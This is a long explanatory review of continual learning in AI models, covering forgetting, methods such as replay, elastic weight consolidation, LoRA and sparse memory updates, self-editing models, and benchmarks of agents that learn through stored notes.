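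Gradient descent can also provably follow the best solution indefinitely if each change of task moves that solution only slightly. The proof assumes that the solution sits in a bowl-shaped region of the loss and that each new task is a slightly transformed version of the last. Many real tasks probably don't meet the second condition.

Abrupt changes seem to explain much of the loss in these tests, but not all of it. Liu and Mou still saw a minor loss after the 35th task in one experiment. Dohare and colleagues had also tested changing only one bit of the input at a time, and errors still rose, although that network had just five hidden units. In their most worrying result for AI agents, a simulated ant learned to walk on a floor that never changed. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time. An agent's own behaviour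 affects the data it learns from, so that data can shift even when the environment doesn't change.

Penalising large weights or occasionally resetting little-used units prevented most of the problem, so it isn't inherent in neural networks. Language model training already includes some techniques that help, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small.

### Whether larger models forget less

Most of the early work used small networks, and researchers disagree about how far its results apply to large ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of the language model BLOOMZ on five writing tasks in the same order, from simplifying text to composing headlines. They then tested the models on reasoning and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The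 forgetting figures below show the percentage fall from the original MMLU score, averaged over the five stages of training.

| Weights | MMLU before | MMLU after | Forgetting | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5% | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7% | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6% | 56.2 | 47.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4% | 59.2 | 49.2 |

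MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model started barely above that, so its score had almost no room to fall. On reasoning, the largest model's final score was higher than the smallest model's starting score. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' better starting scores may explain the trend. Earlier training made a bigger difference than size. LLaMA and Alpaca each have 7 billion weights, but Alpaca had already been trained on a broad set of instructions. Forgetting on MMLU was 34.6% for LLaMA and 18.1% for Alpaca.

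*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found the opposite trend in image models. The researchers pretrained models on about 14 million pictures, taught them to sort five kinds of image and then taught them five other kinds. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. To check whether better starting scores explained the benefit of pretraining, the researchers cut short the pretrained models' training on the first task so that their scores matched those of models without pretraining. The pretrained models still forgot less. Without pretraining, larger size brought no clear benefit.

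This is better evidence than the trend in Luo and colleagues' results, but Ramasesh and colleagues measured the loss of a task that the model had just learned, while Luo and colleagues measured the loss of general knowledge it had before the new training. The title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that pretraining helps in robotics too.

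Larger networks may forget less because gradients from different tasks interfere less. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that network width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* attributes this partly to gradients that overlap less between tasks. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√n (on a scale where 1 means the same direction), which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Real gradients aren't random, and those from related tasks should overlap more than this, but a larger network still has more directions in which to learn without disturbing old skills.

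Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, come closest to settling the dispute, because they varied model size and length of pretraining separately. They pretrained small language models on English, then fine-tuned them until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same pretraining loss, but among models of the same size, those pretrained for longer forgot more.

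Their explanation is spare capacity. Earlier research estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once it is full, it can only learn something new by overwriting something old. Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting, but their image models were probably still far from full. To make small models that are good and cheap to run, developers now train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, although 7 to 20 would make the best use of the training budget. These models may be among the worst candidates for further learning. Marek and colleagues also found that replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

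Other work from 2026 suggests that part of the apparent benefit of size comes from giving large models relatively little to learn for their size. Han and colleagues trained models of 160 million to 12 billion weights on the same 40 million tokens of Korean. The largest model forgot least, but it also received the fewest tokens per weight. When they extended the training to 160 million tokens, forgetting in the 12-billion-weight model rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats, and they describe forgetting at scale as "deferred rather than absent". A larger model would still be the safer choice for a developer with a fixed amount to teach, but delayed forgetting is much less reassuring in a system that keeps learning for years.

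In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights, the largest in these studies, and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. They trained the models on legal or medical material and measured many abilities besides factual knowledge. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight model gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU but lost 16.4% on a measure of how well its abilities held up in other languages. The models came from three families with different histories, and about half of the training examples were general, which may have limited the forgetting. The study therefore doesn't contradict Marek and colleagues, but it shows that size is a poor guide to forgetting when other things vary too.

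Size may also protect plasticity. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image networks on random labels before giving them a real task. Small networks never fully recovered, but large enough ones did almost as well as if they had started with the real task. Language models of up to a billion weights were still worse at English after spending the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. That comparison is weaker evidence because the models that began with English saw about twice as much of it. However, Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for learning to level off.

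Leading AI companies already train their models in several stages on very different data. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this wouldn't work if large models suffered badly from forgetting or loss of plasticity. That is a good reason to doubt that either problem is as severe as the early experiments suggested. But those companies choose the data for each stage and can test the result before release, whereas a model that learned from its users would have to handle whatever data they gave it.

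## Updating a model's weights without losing what it knew

Researchers have several ways to stop new training from damaging old skills. Some methods include old data in the new training, while others protect particular weights or add new ones. Reinforcement learning tends to do less damage even without special protection. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models, and most of the methods have a known way of failing.

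### Replaying old data

With replay, the model trains on stored old examples alongside the new ones, and every weight can still change. In the two-weight example, replay leads to (1, −1), the only pair of weights that gets both tasks right.

The main objection to replay is the amount of old data it requires, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, expect to grow with the number of tasks. Suppose each task brings 1,000 new examples and the developer also replays 1,000 from every earlier task. The hundredth task then needs 99,000 old examples alongside its 1,000 new ones. Over all 100 tasks, the model trains on 4.95 million replayed examples and only 100,000 new ones. The developer could cap the number of replayed examples, but each old task's share would then shrink as new tasks were added.

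Replay is harder for language models because they go through several rounds of training, and the replayed data have to preserve the results of each. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, call it an "increasingly difficult and delicate strategy" for this reason. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may not have the original data. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, mention earlier work that had the model generate its own practice examples instead. Those examples can only cover what the model still produces when prompted.

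### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method that needs no old data during later training. Elastic weight consolidation keeps a summary instead: the value of each weight after task A, and an estimate of how much that weight matters to A. Training on B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i, which, near a good solution, measures how steeply the error on A rises as that weight moves. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on the weights that matter more to A.

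The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Once the model has learned A, a probability distribution over possible weights captures everything that A's data imply about them, and this distribution can serve as the starting point for B. The exact distribution is too complicated to calculate, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrow where F is large.

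In the two-weight example, the input for task A is (1, 0), so the output on A depends only on w₁. F is therefore 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, and the old weights are (1, 0). Training on B now minimises

½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero only at (1, −1), so for any positive λ the method finds the solution that plain training missed. Protecting both weights equally would not work. With λ = 1, it would lead to (2/3, −1/3), where the model outputs 2/3 on A instead of 1, and 1/3 on B instead of 0.

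The method fails on the same example if the order of the tasks is reversed. The model learns B first, arrives at (0.5, −0.5) and then trains on A. The output on B depends on the sum of the two weights, so F is 1 for both. The model could keep B right by moving the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, but a penalty that treats each weight separately can't represent this. With λ = 1, training ends at (0.75, −0.5), which is wrong by 0.25 on both tasks. To fix this, the method would have to store a number for every pair of weights, which is infeasible for a model with billions of them.

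Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using a different fixed shuffle of the pixels for each task. Standard techniques had given reasonable results on two shuffles at most, while the new method learned a long series with only a modest rise in errors. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With plain training, the total score across all ten games never reached 1. With the new method, the network learned several games but didn't match a separate network for each game. The single network also had a component that identified the current game and a few weights reserved for each game, and a general assistant might have neither.

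One of their checks suggests that the importance estimates are overconfident. They added noise only to the weights estimated to be irrelevant, which should have made no difference, but it did as much harm as noise spread across all the weights according to their estimated importance. A replication under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but slightly impairs new learning.

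### Adapters

The usual kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In place of each frozen matrix of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. Their shared dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

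*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The table shows results for the largest adapters tested, which had rank 256. The new-skill scores are each method's best on tests of programming or school mathematics. The old-skill scores are averages over three tests of common sense and science, taken at or near the end of training.

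| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | Old skills, full | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics questions with answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

After training on code, the adapter preserved far more of what the model knew than full fine-tuning did. After training on mathematics, it preserved hardly more, and it learned much less from the web pages. Adapters with lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so a developer can use the rank to balance learning against forgetting. Full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, which may explain why small adapters learn less.

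Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reports better results for adapters. They learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, as long as the developers applied them to all layers and used a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. They fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. This is compatible with Biderman and colleagues' results, where the gaps were widest after training on billions of tokens.

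For reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by counting bits of information. An attempt graded only as right or wrong supplies about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights adds about 3 million weights, more than enough to hold that information. The company sells a fine-tuning service based on adapters, so it has an interest in the result, but the argument is easy to check.

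*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forget less than full fine-tuning even when they fit the new task equally well, although they can forget more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) combined an adapter with a penalty much like elastic weight consolidation and reduced the loss of old skills by about 4 percentage points. It used substitute data to estimate which changes would harm old skills, and a broader set of substitutes protected those skills better.

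A developer can remove an adapter and get the original model back exactly. But an adapter trained on one task after another can forget what it learned from the earlier ones. Giving each task a separate adapter avoids this, but then learning one task can't help with learning the next.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to confine each new fact to a tiny part of the model. They replaced part of one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-weight language model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only a few of them. The slots are trainable weights, so they are as opaque as the rest of the network.

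Training all the slots that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of them help with grammar and other general work. The method therefore trains only the slots that the new text uses unusually often. It scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of uses in the new batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and n is the number of those batches in which the slot appears. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the uses in the new batch but appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1) = 0. Another slot accounts for 0.5% of the uses but appears in nine background batches, so it scores 0.005 × log(100.1) ≈ 0.023. Training changes the second slot but not the first.

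The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, using several paraphrases of each. Its score on a separate set of factual questions then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods, and needed to update only 500 memory slots per step to do so.

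Part of sparse memory's advantage came from the training algorithm. Its 11% figure came from training with plain gradient descent, while the other two methods used a version of Adam, which Han and colleagues had linked to forgetting in a different part of the model. When all three methods used Adam, sparse memory still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. With plain gradient descent, the other two forgot less only when they also learned less.

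The method protects only the knowledge and skills that the background text uses. When the researchers used the trivia questions themselves as the background, the model forgot significantly more. If ordinary web text rarely uses a skill, that skill's slots could look unused and be overwritten. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only facts, which a system could look up in a document, and that skills such as coding are a harder test. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes one practical limitation by adding memory layers to models that have already been pretrained. It again reports little forgetting on factual questions, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's mathematical reasoning.

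### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. Reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model produces itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can.

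The reward depended only on whether the model succeeded. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

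To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the trained model's answers had drifted from the original model's on the new task. For each question, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

drift = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, q(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and the sum covers all possible answers. The researchers then averaged over the questions in the new task.

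Suppose an AI office assistant is labeling an invoice, and "building project" and "Project 12" are both correct labels. At first it uses "building project" 40% of the time, "Project 12" 10% of the time, and a wrong label the other 50%. Reinforcement learning strengthens both correct labels roughly in proportion to how often the assistant already uses them, so the percentages might end at 79%, 20% and 1%. Fine-tuning on examples that all say "Project 12" might end at 1%, 98% and 1%. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but the drift is 1.6 nats after reinforcement learning and 3.2 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned assistant has learned which invoices belong to the project, but it has also mostly stopped using its usual label, which the task didn't require.

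Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation more thoroughly in a small network that first learned to classify digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to say whether a digit was odd or even, a task with several acceptable answers, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Drift on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

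Researchers calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least possible drift from the original model. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched it. Both results suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm. Other researchers had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its also learning from wrong answers, but a version that ignored wrong answers forgot just as little.

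This is some of the best evidence on how to avoid forgetting, though nobody has shown that the relationship holds in the largest models. It also doesn't explain why drift on a new task should damage unrelated skills. The results raise doubts about elastic weight consolidation, because in the small network the size of the weight changes, adjusted for importance much as that method does, accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

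Reinforcement learning is limited because the model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it. An assistant might guess the right budget code, but it won't guess a supplier's new account number. One way around this is self-distillation, in which a model learns from answers it gave when it had extra information. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes another way to limit the damage from an update. If the model can tell from its context which task it is doing, training may be able to target the weights more accurately.

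### Fast weights and slow weights

Some designs let part of the network learn while it is in use. In test-time training, a model trains on an input before answering, using a task that needs no human labels. An image classifier, for example, can rotate a picture and train on predicting the angle. This helps the model adjust to unfamiliar kinds of input, but it gets no feedback on whether its final answers were right.

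Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger, frozen model. The memory network updates its weights in real time whenever an input differs enough from its prediction. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to layers that learn at different speeds. Fast weights take in new information immediately, while slow weights change little to prevent forgetting.

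Google built a model called HOPE on this principle, and it beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. It has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion. The roboticist Chris Paxton said HOPE seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", according to the publication Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the model was probably just forgetting a little less. He added that people still have to supply neatly packaged training data, and that when several learning systems run together, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake. Google's tests didn't cover learning new skills in real-world settings. Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, doubted that the approach would be enough for continual learning.

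Fast weights don't necessarily give a model a lasting memory. If the system resets them at the end of each session, they work like a more compact context window. If it keeps them, they will eventually fill up or overwrite themselves unless something moves their contents into the slow weights. That step brings back the original problem of interference. The designs may still be useful if they make these transfers rarer and easier to control.

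### Models that direct their own updates

In all of these methods, people decide what the model should learn and how. SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models (2025), lets the model make some of those decisions. Given a passage of text, the model writes its own training data, such as a list of what the passage implies, and is then trained on it with ordinary gradient descent. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing data that improves its later performance.

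In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) also removed gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights through a Python session that blocked every kind of training. Each model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, for example to answer practice problems with and without an edit. It also received a report on how it was failing. In one session with a tight limit on length, the model with 27 billion weights ran out of tokens on about 80% of its answers, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct.

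The model compared its internal activity on 20 answers that it had finished with its activity on 20 that it hadn't. It found a direction u that separated the two groups, then weakened that direction slightly in two matrices of an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This removes 5% of whatever the matrix contributes along u. Accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In a second version of the experiment, the software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit, which added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. Each session started from the original weights, so the 6.6-point gain came from that edit alone.

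The researchers also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any tasks. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped extreme values in it and in 19 healthy matrices. This restored accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping only the faulty matrix would have restored it to 55%. The repair also worked on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text.

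The smaller models did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had ruined its answers, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

These results show that a model can diagnose and correct a fault in its own weights. They don't yet amount to continual learning, because the best edits helped the model finish answers it could already work out rather than teaching it anything new. A person can read the code for an edit and undo the change, but from a line like "add 0.5 to this setting" they can predict very little about how the model will behave on other tasks. Fan and colleagues recommend that people test every edited model for safety and approve it before use.

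### What companies have put into use

Cursor uses reinforcement learning to update Tab, a model shared by all its users that suggests the next change to their code. The reward depends on whether users accept its suggestions. If an accepted suggestion earned 3 points and a rejected one lost 1, the model would gain on average from any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance, and would learn to make no others. The training uses on-policy data, which must come from the current model, so Cursor frequently releases new checkpoints and collects the next batch of data from each one.

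Other companies use adapters to give customers different weights. Fireworks AI can host hundreds of adapters on one base model and choose between them for each request, according to Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, intended mainly for customers to fine-tune. The same month, the Chinese company Mind Lab released Macaron V1, which adds four adapters of a billion weights each to a frozen model of 744 billion. These adapters are divided by skill rather than by customer, and cover conversation, agent work, coding and interface design.

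According to Founder Park's article, no team has yet built the complete loop in which a model acts, finds a useful signal in the results and updates its weights without people managing each step. Fallah and colleagues' *CLaaS* is a prototype of such a loop. It stores an agent's recent attempts, trains an adapter on them in the background and loads the new version while the agent keeps working. They tested it on a model with 8 billion weights that had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. Across 100 scenarios, the best version raised the success rate from 27% to 75%.

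Three practical problems hinder wide use of such systems. The first is the cost of serving a different model to each customer. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Macaron V1's base takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so separate copies for 1,000 customers would need about 1,500 terabytes. One shared copy with a billion-weight adapter for each customer would need about 3.5 terabytes. Adapters also take fewer chips to train. Full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. Adapters therefore solve much of the cost problem, but only for customers whose lessons fit in an adapter.

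Feedback is harder to fix. In Fallah and colleagues' test, an automatic checker decided whether the model had kept to the rules, but few offices have such a checker for their correspondence. Many training methods also compare several attempts at the same problem, but a real conversation happens only once. Reusing old attempts helps up to a point. With one algorithm, performance improved when the system kept attempts for up to 25 updates but collapsed when it kept them for 50, because by then they came from a model too different from the current one. A model that learned from every user's reaction would also learn from people trying to corrupt it.

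Combining feedback from many customers would average out some of the noise, but it makes the third problem, private data, worse. If a shared model trains on one company's invoices, details from them could appear in another company's answers, and there is no simple way to remove them from the weights. Giving each company its own adapter keeps their data separate, and deleting an adapter removes what it learned. But the office assistant then has only one office's corrections to learn from, perhaps a few dozen a month, and the developer has to store old invoices if it wants to use replay.

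## Learning through context and stored notes

A system with frozen weights can still improve by giving the model better text, as the office assistant did with its note about Hartley. Learning this way can't overwrite skills stored in the weights, but the right text has to reach the model at the right moment, and in tests it often doesn't.

### Ways to store a lesson

The simplest method is to keep the whole record of past work in the context window, so that each new task starts where the last one ended. No detail is lost to summarising, but the record grows quickly. If every task adds 5,000 tokens, the fortieth task starts with 195,000 tokens of history. Over all 40 tasks, the model reads 5,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 39) = 3.9 million tokens of old material. When the window fills up, the software summarises or drops older parts, which engineers call compaction.

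Retrieval keeps the record outside the context window and fetches only the parts that look relevant. The software typically turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It then fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the list for the current request. The memory tool Mem0 works roughly this way, but it first extracts short facts from the record and stores those.

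A model can also write its own notes and skill files. A note usually holds a fact, while a skill file holds a procedure, sometimes with code to carry it out. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent that kept written lessons from simple science tasks, such as growing a plant, in a simulated world. These lessons raised its score on new kinds of task by 13 points before it had practised them, and updating them during practice added another 7.

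Prompt optimisation improves the instructions that a model reads before every task. In GEPA, a model reviews what went wrong and proposes new instructions, then the software tests them on a few examples and keeps the best version. ACE maintains a "playbook" of entries, which it adds, keeps or drops individually. This is meant to stop the playbook from shrinking into vague advice, which can happen when a model repeatedly rewrites a whole document.

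Cartridges compresses context by training a small component to replace a long text in the model's context window. With the component loaded, the frozen model answers much as it would with the full text. The developer can load or remove the component like a file, but nobody can read it as they could a stored note, so for oversight it is more like an adapter.

### Where a lesson can disappear

Suppose the manager tells the assistant that Hartley's invoices belong to the building project until the roof is finished in June. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides memory into writing, compression, retrieval and revision, and the assistant can fail at any of these stages. It can also fail earlier, by not noticing that there is something to learn. If the manager refiles the invoice without telling the assistant, it may never find out about the correction.

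An agent can also learn the wrong lesson. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that forecast furniture sales each year. After deciding that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later it decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580. It gave the latest result more weight than all its information about the long-term trend.

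Next, the assistant has to write the lesson down somewhere that lasts. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a stream of visual puzzles in which each kind of puzzle recurred with new examples. One agent program kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it as "global". OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never marked a note as global, although the instructions explained the rule.

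Compression might shorten the note to "Hartley: building project" and lose the part about June. Agents often have to redo work after a summary. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote much more in the two tasks after each summary of its coding history, but didn't solve more of them.

Even a complete note is useless if the model doesn't see it. In one of Lenton and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 Flash had recorded a rule for every puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle came next. The model saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned.

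The model then has to apply what it reads. In work by Asawa and colleagues, one agent had notes from several medical studies that would have helped it estimate survival in a new study. The agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the new study and gave all 28 the same estimates.

Finally, stored notes need revising when circumstances change. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch contacts, with a limit of 130 records. The script was reused in later tasks with the limit still in place. Across three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

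If noticing, writing, retrieving, applying and revising each worked 90% of the time, independently, the whole chain would work only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The chain does work in simple cases. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), versions of a frozen Mistral model with and without memory each solved between 5 and 9 of 97 tasks on their first attempt. The versions with memory then improved on later attempts, because they had written down a rule after failing and could retrieve it. But the models were retrying the same tasks, where it is easiest to tell which note is relevant.

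### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2026 to measure whether agents improve with experience on realistic work. It has six series of problems, each with a hidden structure that an agent can discover from earlier problems but couldn't have learned in training. In one series, the agent answers questions about an unfamiliar shopping database that stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Two or three experts in the relevant field checked each series for realism.

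A strong model could score well without learning anything, so the benchmark also runs each system with its memory wiped before every problem. It then calculates

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On the database questions, the coding agent Claude Code scored 22.05 out of 40 with memory and 8.20 without. Its gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 44%, so memory gave it 44% of the improvement that was theoretically available. Applying the same formula to the published scores for each series gives these best results:

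| Series | Problems | What an agent can learn | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | How two code libraries are organised | 27%, Mem0 |
| Mapping radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 38%, plain context |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 | What affects survival across studies | 16%, notepad |
| Querying a database | 40 | Its layout and formats | 44%, Claude Code |
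| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | 7%, Claude Code |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | 75%, notepad |

The table below gives the average results for all 12 systems. "Plain context" means keeping the whole conversation in the context window, and "notepad" means notes that the model keeps updating. A score of 0 matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and 100 is the maximum. The last column comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with somewhat different figures.

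| Model | Memory | Score | Gain (%) | Cost per run | Leaderboard gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 | 12.0 |
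| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain context | 10.2 | 19.5 | $49.6 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain context | 8.0 | 16.4 | $7.6 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.3 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.2 | 3.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Plain context had the highest average score and gain, while ACE, with the same model, cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain. This is probably because writing a note requires guessing what will matter later, while the full record keeps details that only turn out to be useful afterwards. In Lenton and colleagues' puzzles, a simple program that saved and replayed the examples it had seen also beat the notes that two models wrote for themselves.

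But the evidence for plain context is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain matches that of plain context in the paper and is higher on the leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a notepad than with plain context. The margins of error are wide (±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with plain context), and plain context had the largest gain in only one of the six series. Plain context has an advantage partly because it rarely went badly wrong. Sonnet 4.6 gained from it in every series, but with a notepad the model won far less at poker than with no memory.

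Memory often made performance worse. In the survival series, 7 of the 12 systems did worse with memory than without it, and 5 did in poker. Some of the poker lessons would fit on one line, such as "this opponent calls every bet and never folds". These failures therefore show that the agents didn't discover the knowledge or use it well, but not that it was too subtle to record in notes.

### Longer sessions and newer models

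Keeping the full history in context can hurt performance as the history grows. Froger and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had agents solve up to 40 ordinary coding problems in one session and compared the results with solving each in a fresh session. When the software summarised older history to fit a 200,000-token window, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as in fresh sessions. With a million-token window, which held up to 900,000 tokens of unsummarised history, they scored 7.1 and 4.3 points lower than in fresh sessions, respectively. A 32,000-token window hurt performance on a separate set of office-assistant tasks because the software had to summarise too often.

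Training can improve how a model handles its own history. Froger and colleagues trained one copy of a model with 30 billion weights on sequences of assistant tasks, and another copy on tasks one at a time. They tested both on coding, which this training had not covered. The copy trained on sequences did 6.0 points worse in long sessions than in fresh ones, while the copy trained on single tasks did 21.9 points worse. This supports the argument in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that developers can train models to use notes well. Developers would change the weights before release, and the model could then learn through text while its weights stayed frozen.

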